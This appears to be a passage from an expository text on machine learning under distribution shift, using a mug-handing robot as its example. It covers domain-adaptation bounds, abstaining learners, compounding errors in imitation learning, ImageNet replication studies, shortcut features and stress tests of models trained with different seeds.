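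The quantity $d$ is the *divergence* between the two sets of inputs. Any two rules in the class disagree with each other with some frequency in the old conditions and some frequency in the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two frequencies across all pairs of rules. It can be computed without knowing the correct actions.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error (error in the old conditions plus error in the new ones) of any single rule in the class.

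Suppose the class contains the rules "let go if the pull is stronger than $t$". Two such rules disagree about the pulls between their thresholds, so half the divergence is the largest difference between the old and new settings in the share of pulls within any one range. If 30% of pulls in the fifty kitchens and 70% in a retirement home are between 2 and 5 newtons, and no other range differs more, half the divergence is 40 percentage points. With an old error of 1.2% and a $\lambda$ of 2%, the robot errs in at most 43.2% of handovers in the retirement home. It may do much better, for instance if pulls of 2 to 5 newtons are easy to judge.

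The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the rule that does best in both conditions.

1. In the new conditions, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree in the new conditions at most $\tfrac12 d$ more often than in the old ones.
3. In the old conditions they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most as often as their two old errors added together.

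Adding these up gives the old error of $h$, half the divergence, and both errors of $h^*$, which sum to $\lambda$.

To estimate the divergence, engineers can train a second program to tell old inputs from new ones. In the example, the best such program labels a pull "new" whenever it is between 2 and 5 newtons. It misclassifies about 30% of the old pulls and 30% of the new ones, and subtracting both from 100% gives the 40 points again. For richer classes of rules, finding the best program can take far too long, and a mediocre one makes the two conditions look more alike than they are. Estimating the divergence from samples also adds to the bound. For rules that weigh ten sensor readings, 5,000 unlabelled inputs from each condition add 81 percentage points at 95% confidence, and reducing this to 10 takes about half a million from each.

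To test the idea, Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise favourable Amazon reviews of one kind of product, such as books or electronics, and then tried them on reviews of clothing. The classifiers made more errors on clothing when the estimated distance between the two kinds of review was larger. For books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half, so the bound was useful for comparing sources of data but not for predicting an error rate. Under a simplified version of the bound, with figures close to those of the experiment, engineers who have about 3,130 labelled clothing reviews should train on those alone, however many reviews of other products they have.

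The company can't estimate $\lambda$ without correct actions from the new home, because one of the two error rates that make up $\lambda$ is for that home. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled data to measure it accurately would not need to adapt a rule from elsewhere. They treated $\lambda$ as negligible for the reviews, reasoning that words of praise are favourable whatever the product. This is a fact about a domain, of the kind Norton thought inductions rely on, and the company would need a similar fact about handovers. If no single threshold on the strength of a pull suits both the people in the fifty kitchens and people with a tremor, $\lambda$ is large, but the company can't tell this from recordings of pulls alone.

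### Which assumptions are enough

Engineers often make a different assumption, *covariate shift*, under which the mix of inputs may change but the correct action for each input stays the same (or keeps the same probability, if it varies). Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined it alongside the bound's two assumptions, a small divergence and a small $\lambda$. The last two together are enough for learning, at least for classes of finite VC dimension. Covariate shift with only one of them does not guarantee success for any learner, even one that uses unlabelled inputs from the new conditions.

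Their construction for covariate shift with a small divergence is close to Goodman's. Suppose the robot measures each pull in whole grams, and every reading in the fifty kitchens happened to be odd, while every reading in the new home is even. Holding on was correct for all the odd readings. Consider two possible worlds, one in which holding on is also correct for every even reading and one in which letting go is correct for every even reading.

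Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no reading occurs in both places and so no reading's correct action differs between them. The divergence is tiny, because every range of pulls contains nearly equal shares of the odd and the even readings. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, and each answer it gives for an even reading is right in one and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so it errs at least half the time in one of them. Requiring a small $\lambda$ would exclude the world in which letting go is correct, because no threshold rule does well on both the odd and the even readings there.

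The odd and even readings are contrived, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that in realistic data, too, the same input hardly ever appears in both sets, because there are vastly more possible inputs than recordings. Two camera images of a hand are never identical, so almost any pattern of correct actions in the two sets is compatible with covariate shift. The covariate shift assumption is informative only if we also assume that similar images have similar correct actions, and specify what counts as similar.

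The other failure occurs when $\lambda$ is small but the divergence is large. Suppose operators in the fifty kitchens held on for the weakest 85% of pulls, let go for the next 10%, and held on again for the strongest 5%, which were yanks by people who had stumbled. In the new home, every pull is a yank. The threshold rule with the fewest errors on the recordings lets go whenever a pull is above the 85% mark, so it is wrong only about the yanks in the recordings but wrong about every pull in the new home.

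A popular remedy is to give more weight to recordings that resemble the new inputs. Here this means learning from the yanks alone, which leads to the rule "always hold on". If holding on is correct for yanks in the new home, reweighting turns a rule that is always wrong into one that is always right. But if letting go is correct there, perhaps because these people yank from habit, reweighting does the reverse. The recordings and the unlabelled inputs are the same in both cases, and $\lambda$ is at most 10% in both. (Letting go would break covariate shift, since operators held on for the same yanks in the old kitchens. The proof avoids this by giving old yanks odd readings and new ones even readings.)

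Assuming covariate shift limits the rule's error if no input becomes much more common. If each input is at most $R$ times as frequent in the new conditions as in the old, so are the inputs the rule gets wrong, and its error is at most $R$ times what it was. In a household where every kind of handover is at most five times as common as in the test, the expected error would be at most 6%, up from 1.2%. Handovers involving a tremor made up 1.2% of the test, so for a household where everyone has a tremor, $R$ is about 83 and the limit is 100%.

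### Guarantees for learners that may abstain

A learner that may decline to answer can sometimes avoid these traps. Suppose the correct rule in every kitchen is "let go if the pull is stronger than $t$", for some unknown $t$. In the demonstrations, the strongest pull at which an operator held on was 3 newtons, and the weakest at which one let go was 3.2. The threshold lies between the two, so the robot abstains only in that range and can work out the correct action for every pull outside it, including pulls much stronger than any demonstrated. If there were many demonstrations, few pulls in the old kitchens fall in that range, but most pulls in another home might.

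In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors turned this idea into a general definition called *PQ learning*, after the letters for the two distributions. An unknown rule $f$ from a known class gives the correct output in both conditions. The learner gets inputs labelled by $f$ from the old distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new one. It returns a rule $h$ and a selector $g$, where $g(x)=1$ means "answer" and $g(x)=0$ means "abstain". With probability at least $1-\delta$, these must satisfy

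$$\Pr_{x\sim \text{new}}[\,h(x)\ne f(x)\ \text{and}\ g(x)=1\,]\le\varepsilon, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim \text{old}}[\,g(x)=0\,]\le\varepsilon.$$

The left-hand condition counts wrong answers as a share of all new cases, including those where the robot abstains. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a robot that answers only 2% of new cases may get half its answers wrong. The right-hand condition limits abstention only in the old conditions, so a robot in a very different home may abstain every time.

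Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, defined a coarser alternative known as *TDS learning*. The learner receives the same kinds of data, but either rejects the new conditions as a whole or accepts them and returns a rule $h$ for use on every new case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must meet two requirements:

- If it accepts, then $\Pr_{x\sim\text{new}}[h(x)\ne f(x)]\le\varepsilon$.
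- If the old and new distributions of inputs are identical, it accepts.

A TDS learner must accept when the training and test distributions are identical, because otherwise it could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything. It may reject after any change, so it could reject a kitchen even if only a lamp is different. *Tolerant* TDS learners must also accept when the two distributions are close.

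A PQ learner is easy to turn into a TDS learner, which can reject the new conditions whenever the selector abstains on more than a small share of the new inputs. The reverse looks harder, because rejecting a whole set of cases doesn't identify the unsuitable ones. In May 2026, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that it is possible if the TDS learner works for all distributions, with only a moderate increase in data and computing time:

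1. Run the TDS learner on the old and new inputs. If it nearly always accepts, use its rule and answer every case.
2. If it often rejects, it must respond differently to a set of $m$ new inputs than to $m$ old ones. Replace the old inputs with new ones, one at a time. At least one of the $m$ replacements accounts for $1/m$ or more of the total change, so the learner can serve as a test that tells whether a single input is old or new, slightly better than chance.
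3. Combine many such tests to sort the inputs into regions, running the TDS learner again within each region.
4. In regions where it accepts, use its rule. Abstain in regions that contain almost only new inputs. In regions that contain almost only old inputs, any answer will do, because new cases rarely fall there.

The equivalence has a discouraging consequence for *linear separators*, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Fast programs can learn such rules when old and new cases come from the same distribution. But earlier work had shown that PQ learning is as hard as another difficult problem, and the equivalence extends this difficulty to TDS learning. A fast TDS learner for linear separators that worked for all distributions would provide a fast way to learn rules that require about $1/\varepsilon$ linear conditions to hold at once. Whether a fast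 method exists even for two conditions has long been an open question. Klivans and colleagues therefore showed that a fast TDS learner would solve problems that experts believe to be very hard, but they did not prove that such a learner is impossible.

The obstacle is computing time rather than missing information. A program with unlimited time could compute the divergence and accept when it is small. Fast programs exist when the old inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. Klivans and colleagues (2024) had the learner compare the old and new averages of the inputs, of their squares and of products of several inputs. If these agree closely enough, the error of a suitable polynomial carries over from the old conditions to the new, because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with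 Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives fast PQ learners for several richer classes, including rules that combine a fixed number of linear separators, again for well-behaved old inputs.

The learner can also avoid the difficulty if it can request the correct label for any input before it sees the new cases, as Klivans, Patel and their co-authors allow. To learn a linear separator through the origin, it requests labels for many random inputs, multiplies each input by its label (plus or minus one) and takes the average, which points in nearly the same direction as the correct weights. It then answers only for inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that small errors in the weights don't change the answer. If too few of the old inputs are that far away, it transforms the data so that more of them are, and repeats the procedure on the rest. This takes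 a moderate amount of time for any pair of distributions, and apart from a small chance that the whole procedure fails, every answer the learner gives is correct.

The company could do something similar by asking operators what they would do in situations that the program makes up. But some of these situations would combine sensor readings in ways that no handover produces, and an operator may have no sensible answer. The proof requires an answer to every question, and earlier researchers had shown that limiting how far away the queried inputs may be can exponentially increase the resources this kind of learning needs.

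All these results assume that the correct rule stays the same, and the definitions above also assume that it belongs to a known class. If some yanks of 20 newtons call for holding on, the robot with the gap between 3 and 3.2 newtons would still let go rather than abstain, because its design assumes that the rule is a threshold and that only the value of $t$ is uncertain.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also give a guarantee for cases where the assumption fails. Let $\eta$ be the share of old cases on which the learner may abstain. Then wrong answers make up at most

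$$\lambda_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda_{\text{old}} + \text{lowest old error}}{\eta} + \varepsilon$$

of new cases, where $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{old}}$ are the errors of the rule that does best in both conditions together. If both are 1%, and no other rule does better in the old conditions, this is 41% plus $\varepsilon$ when the robot may abstain on 5% of old cases, and 11% plus $\varepsilon$ when it may abstain on 20%. Nobody can check $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ without labels from the new conditions. Klivans and his co-authors had proved in 2024 that TDS learners can't avoid an error proportional to $\lambda$ either, so the option to abstain removes the need for a small divergence but not the need for a small $\lambda$.

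### Errors that lead to further errors

The robot can also create new conditions itself, for example by holding a mug too low, so that the person bends down. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved how much this can matter for *imitation learning*, in which a policy copies an expert's actions.

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and $\varepsilon$ is the policy's average error rate per step in the situations that the expert met.

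1. Over the whole task, the policy makes $T\varepsilon$ wrong choices on average along the expert's path. The probability that it ever leaves this path is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$.
2. Once it has left the path, the demonstrations give no guarantee, and it may make a mistake at every step, up to $T$ in total.
3. The expected number of extra mistakes is therefore at most $T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$.

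If a handover takes 100 steps and the error rate is 0.1% per step, the robot leaves the operator's path in at most 10% of handovers and then makes at most 100 mistakes, so it makes at most 10 extra mistakes per handover on average. If someone put the robot back on the path after each mistake, the average would be 0.1.

The figure of 10 assumes the worst case, in which all the errors come at the first step and the robot never recovers. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the same reasoning gives about 5, because a later mistake leaves fewer steps in which to make others. A robot that returns to familiar situations by itself does better still. But a test on held-back demonstrations cannot show which of these cases applies, because all its inputs come from the operator's path.

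In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). Engineers train a policy on the demonstrations and let it act. An expert then records what she would have done in each situation the policy met, and the engineers add these examples to the data and train again. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. In a racing video game, a policy trained this way stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. A policy trained only on a person's driving did not improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and showed few recoveries from mistakes.

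Ross and his co-authors proved that the best policy from enough rounds makes at most about $uT\varepsilon$ extra mistakes, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate that some policy in the class can achieve on the combined data, and $u$ is the largest number of extra mistakes that one wrong action causes if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an operator can always correct a mistake within three steps, for example by raising an arm that is too low, then for 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1% the bound is about 0.3 extra mistakes instead of 10. If one mistake, such as dropping a knife, can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is $T^2\varepsilon$ again. Collecting the data also means letting an unfinished policy act, and the corrections apply to the homes where the experts gave them.

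Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that plain imitation is often safer than the $T^2$ bound suggests. The derivation for finite classes in the previous section gives a simple version of their argument. Each whole recording counts as one example, and a rule is wrong about it if it disagrees with the operator at any step. With 59,049 possible rules, 5,000 recordings and 95% confidence, a rule that fits every recording leaves the operator's path in at most 0.28% of new handovers, however many steps they have. Even if it then fails at all 100 steps, it makes an average of at most 0.28 extra mistakes per handover.

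This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which starts from less information. A per-step error rate of 0.28% could mean one wrong choice in 28% of handovers or a hundred wrong choices in 0.28% of them. The bound has to cover the first case, with complete failure after each wrong choice, so it permits 28 extra mistakes. Foster and his co-authors extended the argument to much larger classes and to experts who act partly at random. They also proved that without further assumptions about the class, corrections on the learner's own path can't improve on plain imitation in the worst case, although such corrections help in particular problems.

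Counting how often a policy exactly matches the operator works for choices such as "let go" and "hold on", but a robot arm also chooses angles and forces, and a learned angle never matches the operator's exactly. Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie studied such continuous actions in 2025. Demonstrations by a steady operator all lie close together, so they contain little information about how to respond to a small deviation. A policy that responds slightly wrongly can enlarge the deviation at each step. If the deviation doubles each time, it grows from a hundredth of a millimetre to about a centimetre in ten steps.

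A policy learned from demonstrations can provably have an error in use that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the demonstrations, even when the operator moves smoothly and the physical system damps small disturbances by itself. The theorem covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone and returns a smooth, deterministic policy whose action depends only on the current situation. It does not rule out better results from more complicated policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, or from demonstrations that vary enough. Companies that train robots from demonstrations therefore have a reason to include some from less steady operators.

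### Causal models and robustness to many changes

A robot that relies on elapsed time instead of the pull fails with people who are slow to get a grip. One would expect a robot that copes with many such changes to have learned what makes a release safe. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a version of this in 2024. They showed that an agent whose decisions are close to optimal under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate *causal model* of the variables that matter to its task. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and how their probabilities change when someone intervenes on one of them. The agent's model must be more accurate the closer its decisions are to optimal.

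The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the robot gains one point for a safe release, loses one for a drop and gets nothing for holding on. An engineer wants to know the probability $p$ that a person in oven gloves who pulls on a mug has hold of it. She tells the robot that a share $q$ of the coming handovers will be with people in oven gloves and the rest with a machine that pulls but never grips. The robot can't tell which it is facing. On average, letting go is then worth

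$$q\,(2p-1)-(1-q)=2pq-1,$$

so an optimal robot starts to let go when $q$ exceeds $1/(2p)$. If it switches at 62.5%, then $p$ must be 80%. With enough questions of this kind, she can reconstruct the whole model.

The theorem therefore concerns information that someone could extract from the agent's decisions, which the agent need not store as a diagram. The theorem assumes that the agent is told how conditions have changed, and that its decision doesn't influence the other variables that determine its score. A robot whose movements change how a person reaches for a mug does not meet the second assumption. A robot that faces only a few kinds of change may not need a full causal model.

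For the company, the theorem mainly concerns what its data would have to contain. If pulling and elapsed time always go together in the recordings, several causal models fit them, so engineers would have to separate the two, for instance by asking some receivers to take longer to grip. To claim that the robot copes with changes in general, the company needs either such experiments or causal knowledge from elsewhere.

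### Whether change rules out learning

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Landgrebe and Smith draw a much stronger conclusion from changing distributions. They argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour mathematics can't adequately model. The formal part of their argument concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs.

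They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all gamblers, wealth grows by 5% per round, but a typical gambler loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while the typical gambler has about 0.5% of the starting amount.

Landgrebe and Smith then argue that a system used on non-ergodic processes meets cases that the training distribution didn't contain, so excellent test results provide "no guarantee as to future performance". They are right that test results alone give no guarantee, and the theorems about domain adaptation support this. But their further claim, that learning systems cannot acquire models that stay reliable under sustained change, doesn't follow.

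Non-ergodic processes can be easy to learn. For example, someone might pick at random between a coin that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time, then toss the chosen coin forever. The average over one run is 30% or 70%, but the average over all runs is 50%, so the process is not ergodic. Yet a few hundred tosses are enough to tell which coin was picked and predict its future frequency of heads very well. In Peters's gamble, too, a few hundred rounds are enough to estimate how often each multiplier comes up and to predict that a typical gambler will lose. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and argue that such examples don't generalise to real complex systems, because those systems lack recurrent patterns of this kind. But how far a given system lacks them has to be established for that system, because it doesn't follow from the definition of ergodicity.

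A difference between two distributions also doesn't determine how much a rule's error increases. Landgrebe and Smith's condition is met whenever the new conditions include something that the training distribution lacked, such as a mug of an unfamiliar colour. The error may still be low if the divergence and $\lambda$ are small. Black and colleagues' robot put dishes in sinks in homes that were absent from its training data. The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation don't support the stronger claim either. They show that for every learner there is some possible world in which it fails, but Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires every learner to fail in the actual world.

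Their account of human beings raises a further difficulty, because they say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. If so, a finite physical system with finite experience can cope with changing conditions, and change by itself can't be what prevents machines from doing so. The argument then depends on their separate premise that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, whether by writing equations or by training a network. They support this premise by pointing to how much one would have to measure, such as the initial state of some $10^{26}$ particles in a brain. But a robot that hands over mugs doesn't need to predict particles, and they accept that partial models of complex systems can work, for example in language models that produce mostly correct syntax. They don't show how good a partial model can become. They concede, when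 discussing flawed benchmarks, that a test can fail to establish an ability without proving that the ability is absent, and they need the same distinction in their own argument.

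## Experiments that test classifiers on new data

The theorems about changed conditions limit how badly a rule can do, but the limits are often so loose that the rule could do almost as well as before or fail most of the time. To find out how much accuracy trained systems actually lose, researchers test them on data from another source. Much of this work uses *classifiers*, programs that assign an input such as a photograph to one of several categories. A classifier's answer doesn't affect which photograph it gets next, so these experiments don't test how a system handles situations caused by its own mistakes, as when a robot holds a mug too low.

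### Rebuilding a test set

The mildest change is to collect new test data by the same procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. Researchers had tuned classifiers against the same test images for almost ten years, so the proof of the held-out test bound no longer applied, and nobody knew how much the tuning had inflated the scores.

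For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 new images from the larger image collection that the original dataset came from, and two graduate students on the team took the role of the original paid labellers. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Crowd workers followed the original instructions to pick out the photographs that showed a given category, and the new test set contained 10,000 of the photographs they picked.

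Every classifier did worse on the new images.

| Classifier | Original test | New test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet: AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% |

Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the classifiers ranked in nearly the same order as they had on the old images.

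Chance could explain only about one point of the drop on ImageNet, given 10,000 images. If the main cause had been tuning to the old test images, the later classifiers should have lost the most, since they came out of more rounds of tuning. In fact they tended to lose less. On ImageNet, the results closely followed the line

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%,$$

so each point gained on the old images brought 1.11 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, it brought 1.69 points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, despite their efforts to match the originals. They couldn't exclude the possibility that tuning had cost all the classifiers a similar amount.

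The researchers tested their explanation on ImageNet by changing how they picked images from the pool. On average, 71% of the crowd workers who saw an original test image had agreed that it showed its category. The researchers made three new test sets with average agreement of 73%, 85% and 93%, and checked by hand that the labels were correct. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the first set and 3.2 on the second, and rose by 2.1 on the third. The choice of images, which an accuracy figure alone doesn't reveal, therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) developed since AlexNet.

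The home robot's makers could easily make a similar choice without noticing. If they recorded handovers in fifty more kitchens and the operators threw out recordings in which the receiver fumbled, the robot would score higher than in a test that included the fumbles, even though every recording was genuine.

The 2019 classifiers are out of date, but later work has found the same pattern. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, discuss two newer alternatives to ImageNet, LAIONet (2025) and ImageNot (2026). On both, accuracy was much lower but the classifiers' ranking was stable. Salaudeen and Hardt, who built ImageNot, also took six learning algorithms that had each improved results on ImageNet, trained them from scratch on ImageNot, and found similar gains.

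### Accuracy in old and new conditions

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined whether accuracy in new conditions also follows accuracy in the original conditions when the change is larger. They trained more than 3,000 models, tested each one on data from the same conditions as its training data and on data from new conditions, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. In one case, the models learned from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 and then classified images from 2016 to 2018. In another, the models identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras at new locations.

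For many of these changes, the models lay close to a fitted line, though well below the line of equal accuracy. For the satellite images, the fitted line accounted for 98% of the variation in new accuracy. Training longer, adding data from the old conditions or changing the network size moved models along this line but not off it. Ben-David and colleagues' bound does not predict this pattern, because it only limits how far the two accuracies can differ.

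Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each classifier has a skill $s$ and each image a difficulty $\tau$, and the classifier labels the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the difficulties in a test set also follow a bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

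$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to both sides leaves a linear function of $s$. Accuracies on two test sets therefore lie on a straight line when plotted against each other on this scale, which Miller and colleagues also used. Suppose difficulty has a variance of 1 in both sets and a mean that is 0.5 higher in the second. A classifier that scores 90% on the first set then scores 82% on the second, a drop of 8 percentage points, while one that scores 80% on the first drops 11 points to 69%.

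In this model, one number describes how good a classifier is at everything. Recht and colleagues did not claim that it was the true explanation, and Miller and colleagues found cases that don't fit it. In one, classifiers trained to detect tumours in images of tissue from several hospitals were tested on images from another hospital, which stained and photographed its samples differently. Among classifiers with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals, accuracy on images from the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

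The researchers also added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, and the line accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy. When the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images, the line accounted for 93%. Training first on other data can also move models off the line. On the animal photographs, models that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different trend from those that had not, though both groups followed the same trend on the satellite images.

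The company would therefore have to find out whether a line exists for handovers in retirement homes before using it to predict the robot's accuracy there. This would require testing several robots in such homes, in situations where the correct action is known, and the company could test the robot it wants to sell at the same time.

A line through averages can also hide a failure. Suppose robot A succeeds in 95% of handovers to people without a tremor and 60% of those to people with one, while robot B succeeds in 98% and 0%. If people with a tremor account for 1.2% of handovers, the averages are 94.6% for A and 96.8% for B. In every town with this mix of customers, a plot of old against new averages would show B as an improvement. For the satellite images, Miller and colleagues measured new accuracy in whichever region of the world a model did worst. This can reveal a failure concentrated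 in one region, but not one in a group that nobody thought to separate.

### Finding out which features a model uses

A shortcut can raise a model's score on held-back examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the surgical ink markings doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images and in any test images from the same source. But the network is meant to help doctors make that judgement, so in use the lesions would not yet be marked.

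Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, discuss a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the wolf pictures. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that researchers typically call a correlation "spurious" when it doesn't hold at test time. By that definition, whether the correlation between snow and wolves is spurious depends on where people will use the classifier. Grote and colleagues note that in less clear cases, it can be hard to tell whether a feature will help or hurt when conditions change.

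Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing only that feature in the input. D'Amour and colleagues did this with a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The model was trained on the hospital records of 703,782 patients. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have this measured in the morning with other routine tests, but staff may order extra measurements at other times for patients who need closer monitoring. The time of a test and the other tests ordered with it are therefore clues to what the staff already suspect.

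The researchers shifted all the times in the test records by a fixed amount. In a second version, they also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The model did worse on the altered records, especially with both changes, and some of its risk estimates crossed the threshold for predicting an injury. It had evidently relied on hospital routine as well as on the patients' condition. Some of this reliance may be legitimate, since kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contain real medical information. But the time of day was not needed for accuracy on the ordinary test, since a model trained without it did just as well.

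Software that highlights the parts of an input a model seems to rely on would make it easier to look for shortcuts, but Grote and colleagues warn that leading tools of this kind can disagree with each other, give wrong explanations and be manipulated. Changing the input gives more direct evidence, though only about features that somebody thought to change.

Models can also learn shortcuts that a task doesn't require. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied simple classifiers on tasks easy enough that one would expect them to succeed without relying on features that merely correlate with the label, such as an image's background. The classifiers relied on these features anyway, and the researchers traced this to two kinds of imbalance, one geometric and one statistical, that such a correlation creates in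 the training data.

The corresponding experiment for the handover robot is to have receivers wait three seconds before pulling on the mug and see whether the robot lets go too early.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

Training a network involves many arbitrary choices, such as its starting weights, which a computer makes using a number called the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model many times on the same data with different seeds. They then gave the models *stress tests*, which use inputs designed to reveal how a model behaves in a particular respect.

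In one experiment, researchers trained 50 networks on ImageNet. Their accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated images. Accuracy varied much less under some other changes. For example, the standard deviation was 0.2 points on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

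A second case involved BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers trained it five times from scratch, then trained each of the five versions 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were right in 96.0% to 96.5% of ordinary test cases. In the stress test, each sentence contained enough information to identify the right person, but a model could instead guess from the pronoun's gender and a profession mentioned in the sentence. The correlation between a model's preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This correlation was almost unrelated to the model's accuracy on the ordinary test.

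Philosophers of science say that data *underdetermine* a theory when rival theories fit the data equally well but disagree about other cases. Goodman constructed such a rival by hand, using a definition that mentions a date. Here, an ordinary training program produced rivals when only the seed was changed.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simulated epidemic. Suppose infected people pass on a disease at a rate of $\beta$ per day and remain infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everyone can still catch it, the number of infected people grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts show only this difference. A rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and under 5% in the second. More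 counts from the first week won't distinguish the two cases, but a study of how long patients remain infectious would. Similarly, a stress test supplies evidence that the ordinary test lacks.

The ink on the skin images is a different problem, because a network that ignored it would do worse on the training data and on test data from the same source. Every training run would therefore probably use the ink. When several rules do equally well, by contrast, the seed may determine which one the network learns, and engineers can add a further requirement without giving up accuracy on the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues advise against simply averaging the models' predictions, because some of the models may do badly in new conditions.

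These results are compatible with the close relationship that Miller and colleagues found between old and new accuracy, because the two teams made different comparisons. Miller and colleagues compared models of widely varying accuracy, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were almost equally accurate on the ordinary test. Among such models, small deviations from the trend line matter most. A company choosing between robots with test scores of 98.8% and 80% has good reason to expect the first to do better in a new kitchen too. Scores of 98.8% and 98.7% are little help in choosing, and so are the results of an earlier robot from the same training program, because that robot was trained with a different seed.

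### From a test score to a claim about use

D'Amour and colleagues treat a stress test as a check on a "contract", an explicit statement of how the model should behave. For the robot, the contract might be that it drops at most 2% of mugs when the receiver is slow to grip. Thirty drops in a hundred such handovers would show, for all practical purposes, that the robot breaks this contract, whatever its average score. No drops in a thousand would be evidence that it meets the contract, but only for slow grips like those tested.

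A robot that passes this test may not cope with wet hands or poor light, so each contract needs its own test. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in BERT models they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Among 100 models with nearly equal ordinary scores, performance on one stress test was usually only weakly related to performance on another, except where the two tests examined much the same ability.

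It also follows that anyone who calls a model robust must say which changes it is robust to. Grote and colleagues adopt a definition on which a model is robust if its performance stays fairly stable under some range of changes. The context determines which changes one can reasonably expect, and the acceptable drop in performance depends on how harmful errors would be. A robot that drops 3% of objects in dim kitchens might be robust enough to hand over plastic cups but not knives.

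Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what else has to be true before a score supports a broader claim. They borrow from the theory of psychological testing, where researchers have long had to justify the step from a test result to a statement about intelligence. If $M(F)$ stands for the scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ for additional assumptions and $I$ for the conclusion, the inference has the form

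$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

The more ambitious the conclusion, the more assumptions it needs. Applied to the robot, four of the steps they distinguish look like this:

| Conclusion | What the company has to show |
| --- | --- |
| The robot will do as well on fresh handovers from the same source. | The test handovers are independent of the robot's training and of each other, come from that source and are numerous enough. |
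| It will do as well in other relevant tests. | Its performance holds up in other kitchens and with other receivers, and its score is informative about other ways of measuring success. |
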